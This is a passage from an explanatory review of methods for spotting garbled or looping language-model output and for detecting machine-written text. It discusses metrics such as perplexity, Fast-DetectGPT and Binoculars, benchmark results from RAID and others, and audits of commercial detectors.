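Scoring short stretches separately would keep one token's score from being lost in a long average, but it has a different problem. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) collected six-token runs from the output of Pythia, an open model. Pythia had given every token in these runs a probability of at least 0.9, so each run had a perplexity of at most 1.11 in context. The researchers then rescored the runs without the preceding text.

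The new scores varied widely among runs that didn't occur in the model's training data. Some were high, but even the highest-scoring runs made sense. Wuhrmann and colleagues concluded that high perplexity in an isolated stretch isn't a reliable sign of nonsense. The scorer probably had too little context, as with the short Wikipedia passages that Wang and colleagues scored.

### A rule for single tokens

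The alternative is to keep the full context and look at each token's probability separately. *CWM* sets out a rule with two conditions, and Washbourne and colleagues use a version of it. The first condition is that the token's log-probability is at least 2 nats below what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. If V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the probability of the token that the model chose, the condition is

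$$\ln p < -\ln V - 2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{e^{-2}}{V}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform choice would give each token a probability of 10 in a million. The rule multiplies this by e^−2, or about 0.135, and flags tokens with a probability below about 1.4 in a million. The threshold falls to about 1.1 in a million for CWM, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and to about 0.5 in a million for ZAYA1, which has 262,272.

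The second condition is that the token is rare in general. The rule uses the token's number in the vocabulary to estimate this, because the program that builds the vocabulary adds common pieces of text first. In CWM, only tokens numbered above 100,000 qualify, which is about the rarest 22%.

Without this condition, the rule could flag useful words. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" as "reasoning sparks". A model often gives them a low probability, but they can turn its reasoning towards a new approach. The paper separates them from noise with a probability threshold alone, which in one printed example suppressed the ordinary words "We", "also" and "that". CWM's rule does not flag any of these words if they have low numbers in the vocabulary, as common English words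 generally do.

The rule can't detect nonsense made of common words. "Lantern the seven quickly because harbour of argues" would probably pass, however improbable each word was in context.

The two reports disagree about whether the rule is good enough to use in training. CWM's developers discarded every attempt that contained a flagged token. They chose the thresholds to avoid false alarms. They report that the filter stopped gibberish from increasing and worked better than rules based only on log-probability and position. Washbourne and colleagues found the rule useful for monitoring, but not precise or sensitive enough to decide which attempts should earn a reward.

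Both papers could be right about their own model. CWM is mainly a coding model, and a rare token with a tiny probability may nearly always be a mistake in its output. ZAYA1's vocabulary is twice as large, so the thresholds may not transfer. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged attempts from both models and count the errors.

Washbourne and colleagues preferred to prevent stray tokens. They used min-p sampling, which removes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of that of the most likely token. In their most degraded test version of the model, the detection rule flagged 19.9% of responses, compared with 0.1% when the fraction was set at 1 in 100,000.

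That drop is weak evidence that the reasoning became easier to read, because min-p sampling was almost certain to lower the flag rate either way. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, min-p sampling removes every token below 5 in a million, and the rule flags only tokens below about 0.5 in a million. A flagged token can survive only where the most likely token has a probability below about 5%. The change probably removed most of the stray characters, but human readers or a model judge would be a better test of that.

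### Loops while a model is writing

A rule that looks for improbable tokens can't find a loop, in which every token is probable. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why a more refined use of log-probability also fails. The paper examines a monitor that, for each new token, adds its log-probability to the entropy of the model's choice at that point:

$$\ln p + H$$

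Entropy is the average negative log-probability of the options, so in healthy text the entropy and the chosen token's log-probability cancel on average, and their running total stays near zero. In a confident loop, the chosen token has a probability close to 1, so its log-probability and the entropy are both close to 0, and the total again stays near zero. Because the monitor sounds an alarm only when the total drifts too far, it does not detect the loop.

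In a test on artificial streams of tokens, the monitor raised an alarm for only 42% of confident loops, but for 63% of healthy streams. A replacement that also checked directly for repetition caught every loop and raised no false alarms. The streams were built to isolate this one mechanism, so the perfect result doesn't show how well the replacement would work on real text, but the original monitor's failure follows from its formula.

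During training, Washbourne and colleagues check for repetition by compressing the sequence of token numbers piece by piece. The compression program can shorten a piece by referring back to matching material in the previous 1,024 bytes. If any piece shrinks to less than 5% of its original size, the attempt earns no reward, even if it ends with the right answer. Otherwise the model could learn that repeating itself before answering is acceptable.

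The check can only detect repetition within 1,024 bytes, or 256 tokens if each token number takes up four bytes. Most real loops are much shorter, but Franca and Tong's list of 400 common tokens repeats at a longer distance, so it would probably pass.

### How often models loop

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found loops in 6.8% of 256,000 texts from sixteen open models. The models received only a brief opening with no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark, and could write up to 4,096 tokens. Kwon and Zou counted a text as looping if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text.

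The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Qwen's repeated phrases averaged 250 characters and often included polite formulas such as "let me know". Those from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, averaged 42 characters, and a third of them were just the marks that open and close a block of code. Some of Llama's loops consisted of links to social media accounts, and at least one text contained links to real personal accounts.

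These rates don't describe ordinary chatbot use, because Kwon and Zou left out the hidden formatting that normally marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. When they included it, the models often responded to the same openings by briefly asking what the user wanted, and such short replies are unlikely to fall into a loop.

The definition is also strict. It excludes "The museum opens at nine" written three times in a row, and a loop in which a number changes each time. The true share of repetitive text was therefore probably above 6.8%.

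Loops usually began late, on average after 2,972 characters (roughly 700 tokens of English) in DeepSeek's output and after more than 6,000 characters in Qwen's and GPT-OSS's. Holtzman and colleagues found loops in fewer than 1% of texts from nucleus sampling, but they stopped at 200 tokens. A test that short would miss most of the loops that Kwon and Zou counted. More than 96% of loops continued until the text reached its maximum length.

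### Speech models in long conversations

Full-duplex speech models listen and talk at the same time, producing output many times a second even while the other person is speaking. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*. They played each model one side of 40 recorded human conversations for up to an hour, and had it talk to a chatbot in 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Every model either broke down or ran out of memory.

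The model began one conversation normally, introducing itself as Alex from the Seattle area. After six minutes it was repeating "you go back to your normal life". After nine it fell silent, and at thirteen it was saying "core offensive of the core the good blue of the event seven".

Kim and colleagues used a separate measure for each of these faults.

| Fault | How they detected it |
|---|---|
| Repetition | At least 30% of the four-word sequences in a 32-word stretch are repeats, twice in a row |
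| Silence | Fewer than three words a minute for two minutes |
| Gibberish | Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies a minute of speech as gibberish |

A stretch of 32 words contains 29 overlapping four-word sequences, so at least nine of them have to be repeats. Silence needs its own measure because a silent model produces no text to score. An evaluator who computed only perplexity or fluency would have no result for the silent minutes and might not notice the problem.

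Eight people listened to samples without knowing the judge's verdicts. The judge never labeled normal speech as gibberish, but it sometimes missed speech that the listeners considered gibberish, so its gibberish counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

Two of the models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, keep only the most recent four minutes in memory. Kim and colleagues traced the models' gibberish to the point when the first entry drops out of that memory. In training, the memory had probably always begun with an entry computed with nothing before it, so the models never learned to work without one. Every run produced gibberish when the researchers kept none of the early entries, but keeping just the first prevented it in all runs. Keeping a different early entry instead didn't reliably prevent it.

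They also varied the length of the memory. Gibberish began after about 2.7 times that length, or roughly eleven minutes for a four-minute memory. Earlier tests of such models covered at most a few rounds of conversation, too short for the problem to appear.

Repetition came instead from words already in the model's recent speech. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into that speech, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. Holtzman and colleagues had seen the same effect in written text.

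Kim and colleagues combined keeping the first memory entry with making recently used words less likely. The share of conversations with gibberish fell from 100% to 0% in both models. Repetition fell from 65% to 0% in Moshi and from 90% to 2.5% in PersonaPlex. Long silences became rare in Moshi but still occurred in 47.5% of PersonaPlex's conversations. Since the judge misses some gibberish, the true rate after the repair may be a little above zero, but the fall from 100% is far too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

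### Discarding garbled output

Researchers often remove garbled texts before they analyse the rest, and this can change their results. Suppose a study discards a share d of its outputs, and a share s of the remaining ones have some property. Depending on how many of the discarded outputs had it too, the share among all outputs lies between these limits:

$$(1-d)\,s \quad \text{and} \quad (1-d)\,s + d$$

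Kwon and Zou studied which topics each family of models prefers. When a text began to loop, they cut it at that point and kept the readable part, so most of these texts could still count towards a topic. They dropped 3.8% of the texts because the model that assigned the topics marked them as "unknown" or "failed". Among the rest, programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of GPT-OSS's output and 22.7% of Qwen's. If each family lost 3.8%, the shares among all texts lie between 49.7% and 53.5% for GPT-OSS and between 21.8% and 25.6% for Qwen, so GPT-OSS's share is larger whatever the dropped texts contained.

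Smaller differences are less certain. Religious content made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output and 2.6% of Qwen's, but the same calculation gives ranges of 4.4% to 8.2% for DeepSeek and 2.5% to 6.3% for Qwen. Because these ranges overlap, the missing texts could reverse the order. This is unlikely, since most of Qwen's missing texts would have to be religious and few of DeepSeek's. Readers can check this only if a study reports how much text it removed.

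When a filter is used in training, the model learns from whatever passes it. An attempt full of nonsense made from common words passes CWM's rule and can earn a reward if its answer is right. Training could then replace one kind of gibberish with another that the rule doesn't detect.

Discarding garbled answers is riskiest when the treatment under study garbles the text, as in steering. For example, researchers might collect 200 answers at each of two steering strengths. At the lower strength, 10 answers are garbled and 120 of the other 190 show the intended persona. At the higher strength, 100 are garbled and 80 of the other 100 show it. The higher strength looks better among readable answers (80% against 63%) but is worse among all answers (40% against 60%). Someone who planned to use the steered model would care about the comparison among all answers.

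## How machine-text detectors work, and benchmark tests of the open ones

A teacher with an essay or a website with a product review doesn't know what wrote the text, unlike someone who finds a garbled answer while testing a model. The text usually reads well, so its readability doesn't reveal the source. Some detectors use subtler signs in the token probabilities that an existing model assigns to the text, and these need little or no training. Others are trained on labelled examples or prompt a chatbot to say who wrote the text.

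### A plain perplexity threshold

The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. In a March 2026 benchmark, Baidya and colleagues tested this method on two collections of answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with answers from ChatGPT, and ELI5 pairs human answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model. With GPT-2 Small as the scorer, median perplexity was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's in HC3, and 40.4 for human answers and 18.0 for Mistral's in ELI5. The AUROC was 0.91 on both. A version of GPT-2 about thirteen times larger did no better on HC3 and only slightly better on ELI5.

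Those were everyday questions and answers. A single threshold works less well when subjects differ in how predictable they are, because a recipe written by a person can easily have lower perplexity than a surreal short story written by a machine. More refined methods therefore estimate how predictable a particular text should be and measure how far its actual predictability differs from that estimate.

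### Comparing a text with close variants

*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a detector of the same name that compares a text with slightly reworded copies of itself. One model rewrites small parts of the text, typically about 15% of the tokens, and produces around a hundred versions. A second model then scores the original and all the versions. If p(x) is the probability of the original and x̃ stands for a rewritten version, the score is

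$$d(x) = \ln p(x) - \text{average of } \ln p(\tilde{x})$$

Machine-generated text tends to use probable wording, so most changes make it less probable and d is positive. A person's wording is less closely tied to the model's probabilities, so replacing a word may raise or lower the text's probability, and d tends towards zero.

The method is slow because changing one word alters the context for every later word, so the scorer has to process each version from the beginning. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoid this by considering alternatives for one token at a time while leaving the preceding text as it was. A single pass through the original already gives the probability of every alternative at every position. If the same model proposes the alternatives and scores them, the result is

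$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (\ln p_t + H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t v_t}}$$

For each position t, p is the model's probability for the token in the text, H is the entropy of the model's prediction, and v is the variance of the log-probability across the possible tokens. The numerator measures how much more probable the actual tokens are than tokens drawn at random from the model's prediction. The denominator scales this difference by the variation expected by chance.

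In tests by Bao and colleagues, machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0. The new method took 233 seconds to do work that took DetectGPT 22 hours. It was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.989 against DetectGPT's 0.955 when the model that wrote the text also scored it. ChatGPT's and GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so a different model scored their texts, and the average was 0.934 for the new method and 0.723 for DetectGPT.

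### Dividing by the expected surprise

Binoculars, the detector from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, uses two closely related models, normally the base and chat versions of Falcon-7B. One of them, the performer, scores the text in the usual way. The other, the observer, supplies its own predictions for each position, and the program works out how improbable the performer would find tokens drawn from those predictions. The average of that second quantity is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, and the detector's score is the ratio

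$$B = \frac{-\sum_t \ln q_t(x_t)}{-\sum_t \sum_j o_t(j)\,\ln q_t(j)}$$

Here x is the token at position t in the text, j runs over the whole vocabulary, q is the performer's probability and o is the observer's. A low ratio means the text is more predictable than expected from its context, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

Suppose a story contains "The lighthouse checked its", and only three continuations are possible. The observer gives "receipts" a probability of 0.5, "lamp" 0.3 and "ledger" 0.2, while the performer gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 1.05. The actual value is 0.92 if the next word is "receipts", which is below the expected value, and 1.61 if it is "ledger", which is above it.

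The invented figures below, summed over whole texts, show why this helps with strange requests. A person and a machine each write about boiling an egg and about a lighthouse that audits tax returns.

| Text | Perplexity | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine, egg | 5.0 | 1.60 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Person, egg | 8.2 | 2.10 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Machine, lighthouse | 11.0 | 2.40 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
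| Person, lighthouse | 23.3 | 3.15 | 3.0 | 1.05 |

No perplexity threshold sorts these four texts correctly, because any threshold high enough to flag the machine's lighthouse story also flags the person's egg instructions. A threshold of 0.9 on the ratio sorts all four correctly, because the odd subject raises both the numerator and the denominator. The real GPT-4 passage about the capybara astrophysicist had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above average for both human and machine text, and DetectGPT classified it as human. Its ratio was 0.73, far below the threshold of 0.901 under which Binoculars classifies text as machine-generated.

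The ratio can't correct for text the models have memorized. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and the detector classified three of the eleven famous texts in the same test as machine-written.

### Shuffling the sentences

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) is based on the idea that machine text depends more on the order of its sentences than human text does. The program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is one sentence long. It uses a single small model, GPT-Neo, to compute the text's perplexity before and after shuffling. It derives five measurements from the two values: their sum, their difference, their ratio, the logarithm of the ratio, and the percentage change.

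The program needs examples to interpret these measurements. For each kind of text, such as news or recipes, La Cava and Tagarelli fit one curve to the values that each measurement takes in human texts and another to its values in machine texts. For a new text, each measurement counts as a vote for whichever curve is higher at the text's value, and the majority decides. For example, if the ratio after shuffling is 1.4, and that value is three times as common among machine texts as among human ones, the ratio counts as a vote for "machine" with a probability of 0.75.

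The program can also ignore a measurement whose value is very rare in both groups, and if no measurement is left, it rejects the text as neither human nor machine. The other detectors described here always give a score on a single scale from human to machine, even for a text unlike any they were designed for. La Cava and Tagarelli call their method zero-shot, meaning it works without training, but a user still needs labelled texts of the right kind to fit the curves.

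### Classifiers trained on labelled text

A trained detector needs thousands of texts of known authorship. Baidya and colleagues used 18,484 human and 18,484 machine answers from HC3 to train several classifiers. Some were existing language models, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with an added output layer for the two labels. Others used only measurements of style. In a version with more than 60 measurements, the most useful included how much perplexity varied from sentence to sentence and how often stock phrases like "it is worth noting" appeared.

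They then tested the classifiers on new HC3 answers and on ELI5, which was not in any of the classifiers' training data. The last two rows show detectors that were not trained on either collection.

| Detector | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 |
| 60 measurements of style | 1.000 | 0.863 |
| 22 measurements of style | 0.977 | 0.783 |
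| Perplexity under GPT-2 Small | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.847 | 0.909 |

Every trained classifier got worse on ELI5, while perplexity hardly changed. RoBERTa still had the highest AUROC, but its accuracy at the usual cutoff of 0.5 fell from 97% to 80%. It gave machine answers an average score of 0.999, so nearly all its errors must have been human answers flagged as machine-written, which implies that it flagged about 40% of the human answers. By the same reasoning, DeBERTa flagged about 85% of them. Both classifiers still tended to score machine answers higher than human ones, which is all that AUROC measures, but many human answers now scored above the cutoff.

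RoBERTa performed better on new generators than on a new collection of questions and answers. When Baidya and colleagues tested it on HC3 questions answered by five open models it hadn't seen, its AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. With ELI5 questions and answers from a small Qwen model, its AUROC fell to 0.858, and catching 95% of the machine answers would have meant flagging 41% of the human ones. The researchers attribute the drop to the change of subject, but more than two thirds of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. The classifiers may have relied on something more superficial, such as how the text in each collection is formatted.

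Builders can reduce false positives by training the classifier on human texts that it tends to misclassify. Suppose it has learned that neat paragraphs with clear topic sentences come from machines, and so flags careful reports by civil servants. If the builders add those reports to the training data with the label "human", neat paragraphs no longer separate the two groups, and the classifier has to use some other difference. Easy examples, such as slang-filled forum posts, wouldn't have exposed the mistake.

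Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, applied this principle to both human and machine texts when they trained a large open model to detect machine writing and explain its verdicts. During training, their program kept measuring which groups of texts the model got wrong and moved on to harder groups. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate rose from zero after the first stage of training to 63.8% at the end. They also changed several other things in the second stage, so the result doesn't show how much the harder examples contributed.

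### Asking a chatbot

A prompted detector either reads the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, as *CrisisFake* does with "AI" and "HUMAN", or asks the model for a score. Baidya and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to mark seven aspects of the writing, including formulaic language and personal voice, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Its AUROC values in the table above come from this prompt, run on 200 texts from each collection.

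Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, the other models they prompted did worse, and the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. Llama-2-13B tended to answer "no" regardless of the text. After the researchers reversed the question, so that "no" meant machine-written, and subtracted the model's average preference for one answer, its AUROC reached 0.81, compared with 0.36 to 0.71 in earlier versions of the test. The first version alone could have led researchers to conclude that the model couldn't detect machine text. When Llama reasoned step by step before answering, its AUROC on HC3 was 0.88, above GPT-4o mini's 0.85, but that figure comes from only 30 texts.

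Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt, which often helps with other tasks, lowered the AUROC on HC3 for all five of the larger models. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.67 to 0.32, which means it tended to rate human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. Mistral-7B scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on its own answers. Baidya and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't recognize their own writing, but one small model is weak evidence for that. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be much better at detecting machine text.

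### RAID, an earlier and broader test

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built the *RAID* benchmark to test detectors on text they weren't designed for. They collected about 15,000 human documents of eight kinds, from poems and recipes to news and scientific abstracts, and had eleven models write a counterpart to each from its title. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the human documents. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that five of the open detectors caught.

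| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral base | Mistral chat | All models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 | 79.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 96.1 | 73.9 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 |
| RADAR | 64.7 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 54.1 | 83.6 | 70.9 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT | 36.7 | 66.1 | 30.0 | 17.7 | 69.9 | 44.8 |

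The classifier trained on GPT-2 caught almost all of GPT-2's text but only a third of GPT-4's. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which weren't trained on any of these models, did better overall. RADAR, a more elaborate trained classifier, caught at least 96% of ChatGPT's text in four of the five kinds of writing that Dugan and colleagues report separately, but less than 1% of ChatGPT's film reviews.

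Text from Mistral's base version, trained only to imitate text, was harder for every detector in the table to detect than text from its chat version. This fits the earlier point that chatbot training can make a model's writing less like human writing.

### What remains at very low false-positive rates

A threshold that flags 5% of human texts is too loose for most uses. A website that receives 100,000 human posts a day would wrongly flag 5,000 of them. With a threshold that flags 0.1% of human texts, it would wrongly flag 100.

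A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at a low false-positive rate. A detector could score 98% of human texts below every machine text and the other 2% above every machine text. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it would catch nothing, because the threshold would have to fall among the scores of that 2%. MAGE, a trained classifier, showed a similar problem when Creo and Ranganath compared sixteen detectors on 5,000 texts from ten public collections. It had an AUROC of 0.913 but caught only 4.2% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Fast-DetectGPT had a lower AUROC, 0.861, but caught 59%.

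*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of 3,000 human texts from RAID, then counted how many of 600 machine texts and 7,521 other human texts it flagged. About 550 of the machine texts contained alterations that people use to escape detection, which lower most detectors' results.

| Detector | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
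| DeBERTa, trained for the task | 82.8% | 7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 |
| Binoculars | 41.3% | 7 |
| Average log-probability alone | 14.5% | 8 |
| Luminol-AIDetect, adapted | 12.2% | 26 |
| RADAR | 0.3% | 2 |

An actual false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce seven or eight false flags. Fast-DetectGPT produced nearly three times as many, so its detection rate isn't directly comparable with the others. NormDetect, Cui and colleagues' own detector, cleans up unusual characters and then combines the Binoculars score with a small trained classifier for each kind of text. Ordinary Binoculars caught 75.5% of unaltered machine text.

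Average log-probability contains the same information as perplexity. It performed poorly here despite an AUROC of about 0.91 in the test by Baidya and colleagues, which shows that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds.

DeBERTa caught the most machine-generated text by a wide margin, though it had probably been trained on text from the same generators. Cui and colleagues still disqualify it because they require statistical confidence that a detector flags no more than 1% of human texts in any one kind of writing. DeBERTa's highest upper confidence limit was 1.20%, for film reviews, where it flagged two of 521 human texts. One fewer flag would have lowered that limit to 0.91%. Checking a rate of 0.1% for each kind of writing would require many thousands of human texts of each kind.

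The result for Luminol-AIDetect conflicts sharply with the one La Cava and Tagarelli reported for their detector. They also tested it on RAID, where it flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts. In the same test, Binoculars flagged 0.5% of human texts and missed 1.7% of machine texts. But Dugan and colleagues found that Binoculars missed about 20% of machine texts even when it flagged 5% of human texts, so La Cava and Tagarelli probably used an easier selection of texts or different settings. Cui and colleagues also had to adapt the shuffling method to use a single threshold for all kinds of writing, which may have made it less accurate.

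### Which models do the scoring

A detector's performance can depend as much on the language model that scores the text as on the detection method. When Cui and colleagues ran Binoculars with the base and chat versions of Gemma 4 12B, released in 2026, instead of the much older Falcon pair, its detection rate fell from 41.3% to 0.7%. Fast-DetectGPT's rate fell from 60.3% to 0.2%. Binoculars relies on its two models resembling each other more than either resembles a person, which may not hold after the extra training that modern chat models receive.

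*SPADE* (2026) runs both methods with three pairs of models: Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Two papers with results for "Binoculars" may therefore describe detectors that behave quite differently, and the 0.901 threshold applies only to the original pair. *SPADE* also includes a newer method, NTS, which scores a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference between the scores.

A poor choice of scorer may explain why Binoculars caught only 1.4% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1% in Creo and Ranganath's comparison. Fast-DetectGPT works on a similar principle and did well on the same texts. However, Creo and Ranganath list later tests by other researchers in which its AUROC was 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46, compared with 0.989 in the original tests. The original tests were easier because the scorer was the model that had written the text.

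### Decoding settings

In the RAID tests, every type of detector did better on text from greedy decoding than on text from pure sampling. Accuracy also fell by up to 38 percentage points when Dugan and colleagues applied a repetition penalty. The penalty divided by 1.2 the score of every token that had already appeared, before the program turned scores into probabilities. A score of 6 became 5, for example, which made the token about 2.7 times less likely relative to one that had not yet appeared.

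On news articles, Binoculars caught 100% of the text GPT-4 generated with greedy decoding but only 0.1% of the text Mistral generated with pure sampling and a repetition penalty. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 100% to zero with a similar change. The commercial models in RAID don't offer a repetition penalty, so RAID has no text from them that uses one, which makes them look easier to detect than the open models.

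The formulas explain most of this. If a program draws each token from the observer's own probabilities, the numerator and denominator of the Binoculars ratio are equal on average, so the ratio of a long text is close to 1, which is also about the average for human text. In the Fast-DetectGPT formula, the log-probability and the entropy cancel in the same way for text sampled from the scorer, so the score is close to 0, again like human text. Both methods detect text that favors likely tokens more strongly than the scorer's own probabilities do. Greedy decoding, low temperatures and chatbot training all create this preference, but pure sampling doesn't. A repetition penalty reduces it by making the program avoid likely words it has already used.

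These settings are easy to overlook because most people use chatbots with the defaults. A detector tested only on default output may still do well in a school but could fail on text from an open model run with unusual settings.

### Length and noise

Longer texts are easier to classify. In the Fast-DetectGPT formula, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the denominator grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose each token's log-probability is on average 0.2 above the expected value, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A 100-token text then scores 20/15, or about 1.3, and a 400-token text scores 80/30, or about 2.7. A threshold of 2 would flag only the longer text, even though the same machine wrote both in the same way. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* found that its detector also improved with length, and La Cava and Tagarelli describe very short texts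 as an unsolved problem for every method.

Typing and formatting errors make most detectors miss more machine text, but the size of the effect varies. Dugan and colleagues measured this effect with thresholds set to give a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Clean text | Misspellings | Extra spaces | Missing "a", "an" or "the" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 78.0% | 70.1% | 74.3% |
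| RADAR | 70.9% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 56.7% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 33.2% |

The older RoBERTa classifier lost 16 to 24 percentage points when the text contained errors that most readers would barely notice. It was trained on clean GPT-2 output and ordinary web pages, so it may have learned to treat small errors as a sign of a human writer.

### Does garbled machine text pass as human?

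How perplexity-based detectors classify garbled text depends on the kind of damage. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* reports a test on complete nonsense, made of tokens drawn at random from Falcon's vocabulary. The average ratio for these sequences was about 1.35, further from the machine range than the human average of about 1, so the detector confidently classified them as human. The paper treats this as correct behaviour, since a working language model would almost never write such a sequence. The detector's "human" label therefore means only that a model was unlikely to produce the text.

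A loop has the opposite effect. Suppose both models give the next word of a repeated sentence a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01. The actual value at that position is 0.010 and the expected value is 0.056, so the ratio is about 0.18, well within the machine range. Greedy decoding, which often produces loops, was also the easiest setting to detect in RAID. The detector would probably also flag text in which a person had copied out one line a hundred times, because the same calculation applies.

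A single stray token has little effect on the Binoculars ratio. If the log cross-perplexity were 2, the token that raised the perplexity of a 400-token text by about 2% would raise a ratio of 0.80 to only about 0.81, so the detector would still flag the text.

Shuffling handles loops differently. A text that repeats one sentence many times is identical to its shuffled version, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. La Cava and Tagarelli found that shuffling usually changes human text less than machine text, so their program might classify the loop as human, or reject it because such values are too rare in both groups.

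Trained classifiers can learn to recognize noisy output if their training data contains it. The training data for the RoBERTa GPT-2 classifier included text from pure sampling, which often drifts into nonsense, and the classifier detected 96.3% of GPT-2's text in RAID, compared with 68.9% for Binoculars. Its advantage disappeared on text from other models, so it had probably learned what GPT-2's output looks like, including its errors, rather than how to recognize damaged text in general.

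RAID doesn't establish how detectors treat badly garbled output from real models, because Dugan and colleagues rewrote their prompts to reduce repetition and removed failed outputs before the test. That was appropriate for a benchmark of readable machine text, but machine-written spam on a website hasn't been filtered this way, and a perplexity-based detector is likely to classify the least readable posts as human.

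## Audits of commercial detectors

Anyone can download and examine an open detector, but companies that sell detectors keep their models private and show customers only a score or a verdict. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists advertised accuracy figures of 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Outsiders can check such figures only by submitting texts of known authorship and counting the errors. In 2023 Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools this way and concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable", as quoted in Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. The leading products have improved greatly since then, but their error rates still depend on whose writing the auditors submit.

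### Six kinds of everyday writing

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tests Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with the open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output. Its 1,992 human texts date from before 2020 and consist of 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each generated a counterpart of similar length for every text.

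With each detector's threshold at 0.5, the results were as follows. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among the four models.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few machine-generated texts only because it flagged nearly everything. Even with its threshold raised to 0.9, it flagged 90% of human texts. On news articles, its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, for all four models.

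Jabarian and Imas then chose the threshold for each detector and genre that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The table shows the share of human texts flagged at those thresholds.

| Genre | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
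| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |

The commercial products made most of their errors on short reviews. At the same thresholds, Pangram missed at most 2% of the machine-generated texts in any genre, Originality.ai at most 5%, GPTZero at most 7% and RoBERTa at most 51%.

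These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same texts they used to count the errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a customer couldn't find these values without a labelled collection of each type of text.

The choice of texts also helped the detectors. Half of the human texts were excerpts from novels published before 2000, many in a dated style that no current model would use unprompted. Some of the copies lacked full stops. An overall false-positive rate from this collection is therefore weak evidence of how often the detectors would wrongly flag a student's essay.

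### A limit on false positives set in advance

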